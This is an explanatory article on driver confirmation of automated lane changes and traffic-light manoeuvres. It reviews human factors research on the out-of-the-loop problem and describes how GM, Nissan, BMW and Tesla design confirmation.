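# Driver confirmation of automated manoeuvres and the out-of-the-loop problem

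## How automation takes drivers out of the loop

Some cars that steer and control their own speed need the driver's permission to change lanes or enter a roundabout. The car proposes the manoeuvre and waits for the driver to agree, for example by pressing a button or touching the indicator or a pedal. This deliberate input is an explicit confirmation. A system is recommend-only if it carries out the manoeuvres it proposes, or lets the driver carry them out, only after the driver agrees.

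The main reason for asking drivers to confirm manoeuvres is to keep their attention on the traffic. A person who no longer steers or brakes has less reason to follow it, and may react late or wrongly when the car makes a mistake or hands back control. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and they observed it in aircraft long before it arose in cars. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They also cite experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to notice a change in how the aircraft responded, and recovered from it less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand.

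Confirming a manoeuvre gives the driver back a small part of the decision. How much this can help depends on what the automation has taken away from the driver.

### What the car takes over

A driver perceives what is on the road, decides what to do and acts through the wheel and pedals, on several timescales at once. Merat and colleagues describe three nested loops. In the innermost loop, the driver corrects steering and speed over milliseconds to seconds. In the middle loop, the driver carries out manoeuvres such as changing lane or crossing a junction over seconds to minutes. In the outermost loop, the driver chooses the route. In manual driving these loops depend on each other. For example, a driver holding a lane in dense traffic has to keep watching nearby vehicles, and in doing so gets most of the information needed to decide whether to change lane.

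The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, taking over the innermost loop. The driver must still supervise at all times, scanning for hazards and stepping in unprompted if the system misses one. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system drives within set conditions and the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to resume control. A takeover is the driver's return to manual control, whether or not the system requests it.

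The duty to watch the road therefore passes from the driver to the car between Level 2 and Level 3. If a driver overlooks a stopped lorry, at Level 2 they have failed at their only remaining task, but at Level 3 they have followed the system's rules, provided the car has not signalled them to take over.

Neither level specifies who chooses the manoeuvres. One Level 2 car may change lane only when the driver asks for it (a driver-commanded manoeuvre). Another may propose the change and wait for the driver to confirm it. A third may decide on the change and begin it, leaving the driver at most the chance to cancel (a system-initiated manoeuvre). Drivers of cars at the same level can therefore have quite different shares of the middle loop. Confirming a manoeuvre involves the driver only in that loop and does not give back any of the steering.

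### Awareness, and where the loop ends

The driver may lose situation awareness. Merat and colleagues use the definition of the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver about to change lane might see a motorcycle in the mirror (the first level), realise that it is closing fast (the second), and foresee that it will be alongside before the car has crossed the line (the third). Awareness can fail at any level. A driver who sees the motorcycle and confirms the lane change anyway has perceived it without anticipating where it will be.

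In lecture slides on automation and awareness, Endsley describes the problem as one of keeping track of the automation's state as well as the state of the system it controls. She cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the crew gave the input deliberately but misunderstood what the automation would do with it. A driver confirming a manoeuvre could misunderstand the automation in the same way.

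"The loop" itself long had no agreed meaning. Merat and her co-authors belonged to a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, and they report that even these specialists differed fundamentally over what the loop was. Their solution separates physical control from monitoring:

- A driver is *in the loop* when in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
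- A driver is *on the loop* when not in physical control but still monitoring.
- A driver is *out of the loop* when not monitoring, whoever has physical control.

The last definition also covers a driver who daydreams in an ordinary car. Monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop as well as watch the road, so it involves all of Endsley's levels. It need not take effort, since experienced drivers do much of it automatically on familiar roads. The working group also treats the three states as regions of a continuum. For example, a driver who feels continuous force through the wheel while the system steers is still partly in the steering loop.

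By these definitions, a Level 2 driver who has handed over steering and speed can at best be on the loop. A Level 3 driver absorbed in a film is out of the loop by design, although Merat and colleagues add that such a driver may in practice need to keep some watch in order to respond to a takeover request. Pressing a button to confirm a manoeuvre doesn't return either driver to physical control, so it can only help by prompting the driver to monitor. The press alone is weak evidence of monitoring, because a driver can press a button while looking at a phone.

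Merat and colleagues summarise eye-tracking studies in which drivers' gaze became more scattered as automation increased, with less of it on the road and more on other tasks. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), compared cars that drive themselves for long stretches with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. With either system, drivers who took up some other activity were less aware than in manual driving. Drivers of highly automated cars have more opportunity for such activities because, unlike drivers using cruise control, they do not have to attend to the road. Much of the loss of awareness therefore seems to come from what drivers do with the attention that automation frees.

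Findings on Level 2 are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found an unsuitable mental workload in drivers using partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. They also report that only some experiments found a marked rise in glances away from the road.

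Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, argue that an operator outside the control loop notices a failure later, may not know how to correct it, and may have lost some of the manual skill to do so. They cite a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

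*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware, and less likely to take over successfully, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. A Level 2 car that errs once a month gives its driver far less reason to watch than one that errs every ten minutes.

### From advice to action without asking

If automating too much causes the out-of-the-loop problem, designers can automate less. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, working on remotely operated machinery, drew up a ten-level scale for dividing the work of selecting, approving and starting an action between person and computer. Four positions on that scale are enough to describe automated manoeuvres.

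| Position on the scale | What the car does about a lane change | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests it and leaves the driver to carry it out | The car stays in its lane |
| Action on consent | Proposes it and carries it out once the driver approves | The car stays in its lane |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces it and carries it out unless the driver cancels | The car changes lane |
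| Action without asking | Carries it out on its own decision | The car changes lane |

The first two rows cover recommend-only designs, and the last two cover system-initiated manoeuvres. The right-hand column matters most when the driver's mind has wandered. An inattentive driver misses a lane change under consent, whereas under veto the manoeuvre goes ahead without anyone having checked it. Consent would keep this advantage even if confirming did not make the driver more aware of the traffic. The advantage is lost if the driver approves out of habit, and consent offers no protection when staying in lane is dangerous.

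A single scale of automation can't show that a machine does much of one kind of work and little of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The model has four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A recommend-only car that performs its own lane changes is highly automated in three of these stages, because its sensors find the gap, its software judges the gap and its actuators steer the car into it. The driver takes part only in selecting the action, after the car has picked the candidate.

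Kaber and Endsley use a finer ten-level taxonomy that separates generating options from choosing among them. At the level they call "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. This is close to a car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver's approval. If the driver can also ask for lane changes that the car has not proposed, both generate options, and the closest level is "decision support".

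Their account of the operator's role complicates the case for confirmation. They list three kinds of out-of-the-loop work, one of which is that of the passive information processor, a person who observes what a computer does and accepts or rejects it. By that description, a driver who approves proposals is already outside the loop. The value of the design depends on whether approval counts as taking part or as watching the system work, which cannot be determined from the definitions.

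### What the early experiments found

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995. Participants did a simulated navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that worked out which choice to make. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, from deciding unaided to leaving everything to the program. At one level in between, the program made the choice and the participant had to approve it. The program then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. The experimenters measured how long those decisions took and how much participants knew about the situation.

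With more automation, awareness was lower and performance after the failure was worse. Intermediate levels of control preserved both better than full automation did. When Onnasch and colleagues later converted the results into ranks for a meta-analysis, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure, where −1 would be a decline at every step. Participants' reported workload showed no relation to the degree of automation, which suggests that those with more automation did not lose track simply because they had too little or too much to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people retain less of the situation when they receive an answer than when they work it out themselves.

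The result supports intermediate control in general. It was encouraging for consent because someone who must approve a choice has a reason to consider whether it is a good one, which takes some of the same mental work as making it. But the result does not establish that approving a finished choice protects awareness as well as choosing does, or whether people who approve proposals notice the bad ones. A later cockpit experiment on consent examined the second question.

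There are also good reasons not to apply the result directly to motorway driving. In a navigation decision, the situation mostly stays the same while the operator thinks, so an operator who has lost track of it mainly decides more slowly. In traffic, a gap that was safe when the car proposed a lane change may have closed by the time the driver has looked up, understood the proposal and pressed the button. The driver's time budget runs from the first sign that action is necessary to the moment when acting is too late, and a delay that would only lengthen a desk task can use up all of it.

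Approval also makes up a smaller share of a driver's work. When an operator's whole task is a series of decisions, approving them one after another keeps the operator in steady contact with the problem. A driver on a quiet road may go many minutes between proposals, and confirming one doesn't oblige the driver to watch the road until the next. A failure may well have nothing to do with a manoeuvre. A driver who has to brake for debris needs to know what is ahead at that moment, and then has to brake and steer competently, which no one in the navigation task had to do.

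Kaber and Endsley later ran an experiment that isolated the act of choosing more clearly. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds and had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. They worked at levels of automation drawn from the ten-level taxonomy, in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation stopped three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to work manually. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments while the experimenters asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

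Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they drew up the strategy jointly with the computer. The comparison closest to driver confirmation is between the "rigid system", where the human selects from what the computer has generated, and "supervisory control", which differs only in that the computer also makes the selection. Output did not differ significantly between the two. However, with thirty participants and ten levels of automation, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and output is a poor measure of awareness.

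*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment. It reported that operators recovered less well from a failure when automation had taken over carrying out the task, but that their awareness was *higher* when the decision part was automated. This conflicts with the simple reading of the 1995 result. It also counts against a design that returns part of the decision to the driver but leaves the steering to the car, since on this evidence steering is the part that would help the driver in a takeover.

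Research on adaptive automation, which switches on and off during a task, supports asking drivers to confirm. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, people performed significantly better in automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. The suggestion was about whether to use automation at all, so it is closer to a car offering to take over the driving than to one offering a lane change.

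### What the pooled studies show about failure

Because single experiments had produced conflicting results, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant automating a later stage of the work or automating a stage more fully. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study by which differences were statistically significant, then averaged the rank correlations. This coarse method shows the direction of an effect and how consistently it appears, but not its size in seconds or errors.

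In one review, more automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (an average of +0.51 over 16 studies) and with worse performance once people had to do the task by hand again (−0.34 over nine). It also correlated with lower awareness (−0.29 over 11 studies), although only five of those studies showed a loss, while four found no effect and two found a gain. The review concluded that no degree of automation brings the benefits without the drawbacks, which undercuts the older advice to aim for a middle level of automation.

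They did find that the harm seemed to increase sharply when automation went from helping people analyse a situation to helping them select an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, this change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. Their explanation is that people who choose an action themselves form a better picture of the situation, which they rely on when the automation stops. Where manual recovery matters, they recommend keeping the operator involved in both selecting actions and carrying them out.

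A car that only recommends manoeuvres already selects actions for the driver. A display that shows a fast vehicle approaching in the next lane helps the driver analyse the traffic, but the prompt "change lane now?" proposes a specific action and leaves the driver only to agree with it. Confirmation keeps the driver partly involved in selecting the action but, where the car does the steering, not in executing it. On this account, a lane change the driver commands should support awareness more than one the driver confirms, because the driver has to decide why and when to change lanes.

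The figure of −0.90 is less certain than its size suggests. Judging by the study-by-study values that Onnasch and colleagues published, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured manual performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable, but they have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complex systems, because they believe these systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be deduced from their parts. Traffic, where dozens of people react to one another, looks much more like their complex case than like a task with boxes on a screen.

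## How cars propose a manoeuvre and wait for confirmation

When a recommend-only car steering itself along a motorway at 110 km/h catches up with a lorry doing 90, it suggests overtaking and waits for the driver to answer. Carmakers describe this exchange in manuals and press releases but leave out most of the timing. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact account, based on a simulated car programmed to follow fixed timings.

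### One lane change, step by step

The sensors detect the lorry and the car slows to match its speed. The driver feels this and may see a message about it. In the simulation, the car showed a notice about slow traffic for four seconds before it suggested anything. If the driver does nothing, the car follows the lorry. To overtake at once, the driver can steer out by hand, which switches the automation off.

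The software then works out whether overtaking is worthwhile and whether there is room. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0, a hands-free motorway system, offers to overtake when traffic holds the car about 10 mph below its set speed and the lane to the left is clear, according to SlashGear's *Nissan's Hands-Free ProPilot Assist Is Good*. If the car finds no gap, it makes no offer, and the driver may not realise that it was checking.

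If there is a gap, the car proposes a lane change. *Navigate on Autosteer*, a page of Tesla's US owner's manual, describes a display of the car's planned path. The driver has time to check the mirrors and blind spot, and can accept the proposal, ignore it or change lane by hand.

The car waits for the driver to answer. After three seconds without a response, a Tesla chimes to remind the driver. In the simulation, the proposal expired after six seconds and the car stayed behind the slow traffic. A driver who ignores a proposal to overtake loses some time. If the lane change was necessary to reach an exit, the Tesla misses the exit and the navigation works out a new route.

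The gap in the next lane changes while the system waits for the driver to confirm. If another car is approaching in that lane at 126 km/h, 36 km/h faster than the car behind the lorry, it gets ten metres closer every second. A driver who takes three seconds to look and respond therefore has 30 metres less room. The system has to check the gap again after the driver confirms, or propose the change only when the gap is long enough to allow for a slow response.

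General Motors (GM) gives the fullest description of what happens between the indicator coming on and the car changing lanes. It covers Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, in a mode where the driver requests the lane change. According to Buick's *How to use Super Cruise*, the system searches for an opening while giving other drivers time to see the signal. GMC, another GM brand, explains that on cars with the right display, a grey line marks the target lane during the search and turns green once the car starts to move across. If no opening appears within a time that Buick does not specify, the system displays a message that it has cancelled the change, and the car stays in its lane.

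Once the car has started to change lanes, it will normally complete the change if the driver does nothing. Early in the manoeuvre, a Super Cruise driver can return the car to its original lane by pushing the indicator stalk the other way. Steering by hand cancels the change at any point.

Super Cruise may also cancel a lane change after the car has begun to leave its lane. It does this if it finds that the driver is not paying attention, can no longer detect the lane markings, or detects another vehicle entering the target lane. It then shows a red symbol and requires the driver to take over immediately. The car coasts until the driver steers. Because it has already begun to leave its lane, it can no longer protect an inattentive driver simply by staying there.

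### Four ways to overtake the same lorry

The driver could also overtake without any help, ask the car to do it, or let the car do it unasked.

| Arrangement | Who detects the need | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Driver-commanded | Driver | Driver, though the car can refuse | Car |
| Proposed and confirmed | Car | Car proposes, driver agrees | Car |
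| System-initiated, with a chance to cancel | Car | Car, unless the driver cancels | Car |

These arrangements differ in who decides and in when the driver checks the traffic. Buick tells drivers to make sure the next lane is clear before they touch the indicator, so a driver who commands a lane change should have looked before the car starts its own search. When the car proposes a change, the driver looks after the car has judged the lane clear, and may look less carefully as a result. With a system-initiated change, the driver has to look and object before a deadline the car sets.

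Muslim and his co-authors tested versions of this choice on 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 60 km/h on a straight two-lane highway until it met a queue moving at 20 km/h. Cars in the passing lane went by at 60 km/h, ten seconds apart. Each driver met the queue four times, once with each design, in varying order. In one design, the car followed the queue. In another, it advised the driver to take over and overtake. In a third, it offered to overtake and waited six seconds for the driver to press a button. In the last, it announced that it would overtake in six seconds unless the driver pressed the button to stop it.

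When the car asked for approval, 36 of the 40 drivers gave it, two took over and changed lane themselves, and two did nothing. When the car announced that it was going to overtake, 25 let it and 15 pressed the button to stop it. Of those 15, 12 then took manual control, and nine of the 12 overtook by hand. These nine objected to the car starting the manoeuvre but still wanted to overtake.

Participants said they gave the last design low marks for trust because six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing. The approval design also gave them six seconds, but the car did not carry out the manoeuvre if they ran out of time.

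The eye-tracking results are less favourable to confirmation. Every driver who changed lane by hand looked in the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds first. Muslim and colleagues found that 11 drivers, almost a third of those who approved the lane change, pressed the approval button without checking that mirror. When the car announced the lane change instead, six drivers, about a quarter of those who let it go ahead, had not checked the mirror before the car moved. The comparison is not quite fair because the second group excludes drivers who cancelled, but it gives no sign that asking for approval made drivers more likely to look. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road and mirrors also did not differ significantly between the two designs.

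The paper's pairwise tests do not support the claim in its summary that drivers trusted and accepted the approval design more than the announced one. Acceptance did not differ significantly between the two, and the only significant differences in trust were between the announced design and the two that left lane changes to the driver. The experiment also demanded little of drivers. The experimenters explained each design just before the drive, each drive contained one decision, and none of the car's proposals was badly wrong. The participants drove a simulated Level 3 system, whereas most cars on sale that propose lane changes are Level 2.

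### GM, Nissan and BMW

GM went from driver-commanded to system-initiated lane changes without a stage in which the system proposed a change and the driver confirmed it. On the 2021 version of Super Cruise, drivers requested a lane change by tapping or fully engaging the turn signal, according to Consumer Reports. *GM is bringing its upgraded hands-free Super Cruise driving system* reports that GM added automatic lane changes for 2022 models, so the driver no longer had to use the signal. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, written for the company's service technicians, lists both functions for 2021 and 2022 vehicles.

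A driver who enables Automatic Lane Change in the settings agrees in advance to several kinds of manoeuvre. The car may then overtake a slower vehicle and return to its original lane, leave a lane that is about to end, or move over to make room for merging traffic. OnStar, GM's connected-services business, says that from the 2026 model year the car may also change lane to follow the navigation route, although it will not take the exit itself. The driver can cancel with the indicator stalk or by steering. Buick says a message appears on the display during the lane change but does not specify a minimum warning time beforehand, so it is unclear how long the driver has to object before the car starts to leave its lane.

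Drivers may keep checking their surroundings when the car changes lanes automatically. In *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) found that twelve people who each used Super Cruise for ten days checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulder in nearly all lane changes, commanded or automatic.

Nissan still requires the driver's confirmation. According to Nissan, Passing Assist on ProPILOT Assist 2.1, the version it now offers in the United States, suggests overtaking once the car detects no adjacent vehicles, and changes lane when the driver confirms. Drivers can let go of the wheel while the car stays in its lane, but must have both hands on it for the lane change. In Japan, ProPILOT 2.0 uses sounds and a display to tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel before the car changes lane, according to *Japan-Market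 ProPILOT 2.0 hands-on notification display*. If the manoeuvre goes wrong, holding the wheel is more useful than having confirmed the lane change, because it shortens the time needed to take over the steering.

BMW also kept the confirmation but made it easier to give. Drivers used to confirm a suggested lane change with the turn signal. Active Lane Change with eye activation, introduced with the 2024 5 Series, lets them confirm it by looking in the mirror on the side of the proposed change. Hanson (2024), in *BMW model update measures for spring 2024*, announced the feature for more models and presented it as a gain in comfort and safety. Looking in the mirror is also part of the check that the request for confirmation is supposed to prompt, but a camera can detect only the glance, not whether the driver took in what was in the mirror.

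In October 2025 BMW announced approval for the new iX3 under United Nations Regulation 171, which covers Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), the UN's category for advanced Level 2 systems. According to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, the iX3 also suggests lane changes at motorway junctions and exits when route guidance is on, and the driver again confirms with a glance. After trying the car, BMWBlog reported that drivers can also start a lane change by using the indicator, or by nudging the wheel a few millimetres while checking the mirror. BMW Group's *BMW Highway Assistant* (2026) reports that customers have driven more than 200 million kilometres hands-free with the system, although that total does not show how many lane changes they confirmed or refused.

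### Why Tesla made the confirmation optional

When Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot in 2018, the system only suggested lane changes, and the driver started them with the indicator stalk, as Electrek reported. On 3 April 2019, Tesla gave American drivers a setting to turn off this confirmation step. The car then changes lanes by itself, and the driver can cancel a change with the indicator or by pressing a notice on the touchscreen.

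Tesla's stated reason was a "more seamless" experience. *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) reported that drivers in the early-access programme overwhelmingly liked the feature, and that the company had found "comparable levels of safety" with and without confirmation when drivers used the system properly. Drivers had by then covered more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot, just over half a million of them with confirmation turned off, and the cars had carried out more than nine million suggested lane changes.

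This is weak evidence that the confirmation was unnecessary. Tesla published no crash or error rates for the two versions. It based the comparison on a review of occasions when drivers took over, which would miss any unsafe lane change the driver didn't notice. The phrase "when used properly" also excludes inattentive drivers, for whom a confirmation might matter most.

The setting was still in Tesla's US manual in 2026. Confirmation is on by default, and a driver who turns it off can choose a chime, a vibration, both or neither as a warning of each lane change. The 2025 European edition of the manual, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, has no such setting. Drivers in Europe, where the rules on system-initiated manoeuvres are stricter, have to confirm each lane change.

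### When doing nothing means stopping

In April 2020 Tesla released a function that slowed the car for every traffic light it detected, including green ones. To carry on, the driver had to press the accelerator briefly or use a stalk to "confirm that it is safe to proceed". Tesla warned in the release notes, reproduced in *Tesla Launches Autopilot Traffic Light And Stop Sign Control* (Nedelea, 2020), that the function would be conservative and slow down often at first, but would control the car more naturally as the company learned from its fleet.

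Two months later, Tesla stopped requiring drivers to confirm when their car followed another vehicle through a green light, unless their car was in a turning lane, according to Electrek's *Watch Tesla Autopilot drive through green light ‘knowingly’ for the first time*. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reported that the change applied only in the United States. Tesla called the change an improvement in its notes but did not explain why a vehicle ahead made the driver's judgement unnecessary, though the change fits the gradual loosening Tesla had promised at launch.

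In the 2026 manual, this exception still applies when the car detects the driver's hands on the wheel. With no vehicle ahead, the car still stops at a green light unless the driver presses the accelerator. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* warns that stopping may confuse other drivers and cause a collision. Failing to confirm a green light, unlike failing to confirm a lane change, makes the car brake when the traffic behind does not expect it, so the driver is under pressure to confirm quickly.

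Tesla's software rechecks the situation after the driver confirms, so the car may still stop if the light turns from green to yellow before it reaches the junction. The software also ignores an accelerator press made before the car has stopped at a stop sign. BMWBlog reports that BMW's iX3 moves off by itself when a red light turns green if the driver is watching the road, and otherwise sounds an alert and waits for the driver to look up.

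### How much time and room a lane change leaves

The time a driver has to cancel a lane change depends partly on how fast the car moves sideways. In autumn 2024, researchers from the European Commission and Vanderbilt University drove six cars with advanced Level 2 systems in live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) analysed 692 lane changes, some manual and some automated, identifying the cars only by letter. Five of the cars changed lane automatically on this road when the driver asked. Car D could also propose a change and wait for confirmation, and car E could start one itself.

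Car D took around five seconds to change lane, and the others took seven or more. Each system changed lane in much the same way every time, with the sideways speed rising and falling smoothly. In the curves that Mattas and colleagues fitted to the data, car D's sideways speed peaked at about 1.3 metres per second and the others' at 0.8 to 0.9. These curves imply that the side of a 1.9-metre-wide car starting in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane would reach the lane line after roughly two seconds if the car moved like car D, and after about three if it moved like the others. A driver who first notices the manoeuvre when the car begins to drift has only that long to look, decide and cancel before the car enters the next lane.

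The only system that asked for confirmation also made the quickest lane changes, but one car is not enough to show whether the two are connected. The researchers suggest that its developer wanted to finish the lane change before the traffic changed. The safety drivers, who rotated between cars, never complained that it was too fast. Long lane changes were more common when car E started them itself than when the driver asked for them. The researchers think its developer may have allowed time for the driver to realise what was happening.

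To judge how much room the cars left, the researchers used the minimum gap in UN Regulation 171. If *u* is the speed of the vehicle behind in the target lane and *v* the speed of the car changing lane, both in metres per second, the gap in metres must be at least:

1.4(*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)²/6 + *v*

The first term is the distance the faster vehicle gains while its driver takes 1.4 seconds to react. The second is the distance it gains while braking at 3 m/s², and the last is the one-second gap that remains after braking. For the car behind the lorry, with a vehicle approaching at 126 km/h, the minimum is about 56 metres. If the driver takes three seconds to confirm, the gap has to be about 86 metres when the car proposes the manoeuvre.

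Only cars A, B and C provided enough data for this comparison, because D and E were running other tests. The study therefore has no measured margins for confirmed or system-initiated lane changes. The researchers found 161 lane changes, including manual ones, in which another test car was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Human drivers and all three systems began some of these with less than the UN minimum margin, which does not apply in the United States. Car C met the minimum most often.

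Car A once cut in so sharply that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s², which is uncommon on a motorway. People in the cars involved judged the manoeuvre unsafe, and the team did not try to repeat it. The safety drivers were deliberately testing tight gaps, so inattention did not cause the incident, but the car's own check had allowed the lane change. Because the system behaves consistently, the researchers assume that owners of the car also encounter lane changes like this.

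## Which errors a confirmation can catch

A confirmation can stop an unsafe manoeuvre that the car proposes, provided the driver sees what is wrong with it. If the car offers to move left into the path of a fast motorcycle, the driver can check the mirror and decline. But if the car is heading for a lorry stopped in its own lane, and the software does not treat the lorry as an obstacle, there is no proposal for the driver to decline. Confirmation can then help only indirectly, by keeping the driver attentive enough to brake or steer without a prompt.

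Spießl (2011), in *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, developed a simulator test in which the car changed lanes by itself and the driver had to spot its mistakes. The car could change lanes when it should have stayed, stay when it should have changed, or move to the wrong lane. A request for confirmation would give the driver a chance to stop an unwanted or wrong-lane change before the car moved. When the car wrongly stays in its lane, it makes no request, so the driver has to notice the error without a prompt.

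Drivers in Spießl's studies had most trouble recognising errors while busy with a task that needed their active involvement. They did better with feedback through the steering wheel. They were supervising a car that acted without asking, so these results concern errors that drivers catch while the car is making them. A recommend-only design depends on drivers catching errors before the car acts, when they approve a manoeuvre.

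### Pilots who had to give their consent

The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris did not show whether people who approve proposals notice the bad ones. The closest test comes from cockpit research on "management by consent", in which automation proposes goals or actions and needs the operator's approval to carry them out.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. A clearance is an instruction from air traffic control that permits an aircraft to, for example, descend to a certain altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the display design.

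Olson and Sarter (1999) define the conflicts more fully in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, a conference paper that seems to describe the same experiment. They separate conflicts over the goal from conflicts over its implementation. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

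Both kinds of conflict could occur in a car. A car that proposes to move into a lane closed for roadworks has the wrong goal. A car could also rightly propose to overtake a lorry, but then carry out the manoeuvre in a way the driver did not expect, by staying out to pass four more vehicles instead of pulling back in.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially when they had little time, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and verbal reports that the automation gave poor feedback and that pilots had difficulty predicting what it would do.

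Any request for approval is limited by what a person can judge at that moment. They can check whether the goal suits the situation, for example whether the lane is open and there is a gap. They cannot tell how the automation will pursue the goal until later, unless they already know the system well enough to predict it. A driver who is right to approve a lane change may still be wrong about what the car will do over the next ten seconds.

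Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected conflicts less well, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising, since distrustful pilots might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps they used the automation less and so knew less about how it behaved, though this is a guess. The finding suggests that telling drivers to distrust the car would not be enough to make them good at refusing its proposals.

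If anything, drivers should catch fewer errors than these pilots did. The pilots were professionally trained on the aircraft and met a conflict in every descent, whereas a driver might confirm hundreds of safe lane changes before an unsafe one. On the other hand, a driver can look directly at a gap, while much of what the pilots had to judge appeared only as numbers and modes on a display. The experiment shows that consent often fails to catch errors, but because the pilots worked by consent throughout, it does not show whether they would have caught more or fewer if the automation had acted without asking.

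### Why people approve bad proposals

Drivers can approve a manoeuvre with one movement, but checking that it is safe takes several. Before a lane change, they have to look in the mirror, look over the shoulder, judge how fast the nearest vehicle is approaching and look ahead again. When time is short, they can skip the check and still get the manoeuvre, as some drivers did in the simulator study by Muslim and colleagues.

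An air traffic controller expects a pilot to answer a clearance, whereas a driver can usually let a proposed manoeuvre expire. Time pressure therefore matters most where doing nothing causes a problem, such as at a green light that the driver has to confirm. A hurried driver there has a reason to approve before looking.

More time would not help with consequences the driver does not think to look for. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, describes how pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular indications to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. They therefore tend to miss anything else it does. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits programmed for the descent,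 because those limits may no longer apply. Pilots do not expect this and often do not check for it.

A driver who expects a simple lane change will probably check in the same selective way. The mirror shows whether there is a car beside them, but not that the new lane ends in 300 metres or that a van two lanes over is about to move into the same gap.

Looking in the right place may not be enough either. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Better displays can help. Spießl tested a display of the path the car was about to take, and drivers recognised the automation's errors best when a head-up display laid that path over their view of the road. Such a display would help less if the path were correct but crossed in front of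 a fast motorcycle.

Once the automation has begun to act, the operator also has to know how to stop it. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew kept trying to land while the automation commanded a climb. According to Olson, they could not work out the cause of the trouble, and the design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A Super Cruise driver can cancel a lane change by steering, but has to notice the mistake first.

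Perhaps the hardest problem is a long run of good proposals. People who work with a reliable aid tend to accept its suggestions without checking them against other information, which researchers call automation bias. This is usually sensible. If 999 proposals in 1,000 are safe, a driver who approves all of them makes only one mistake, and finding it would mean carefully checking every proposal, which is a great deal of work.

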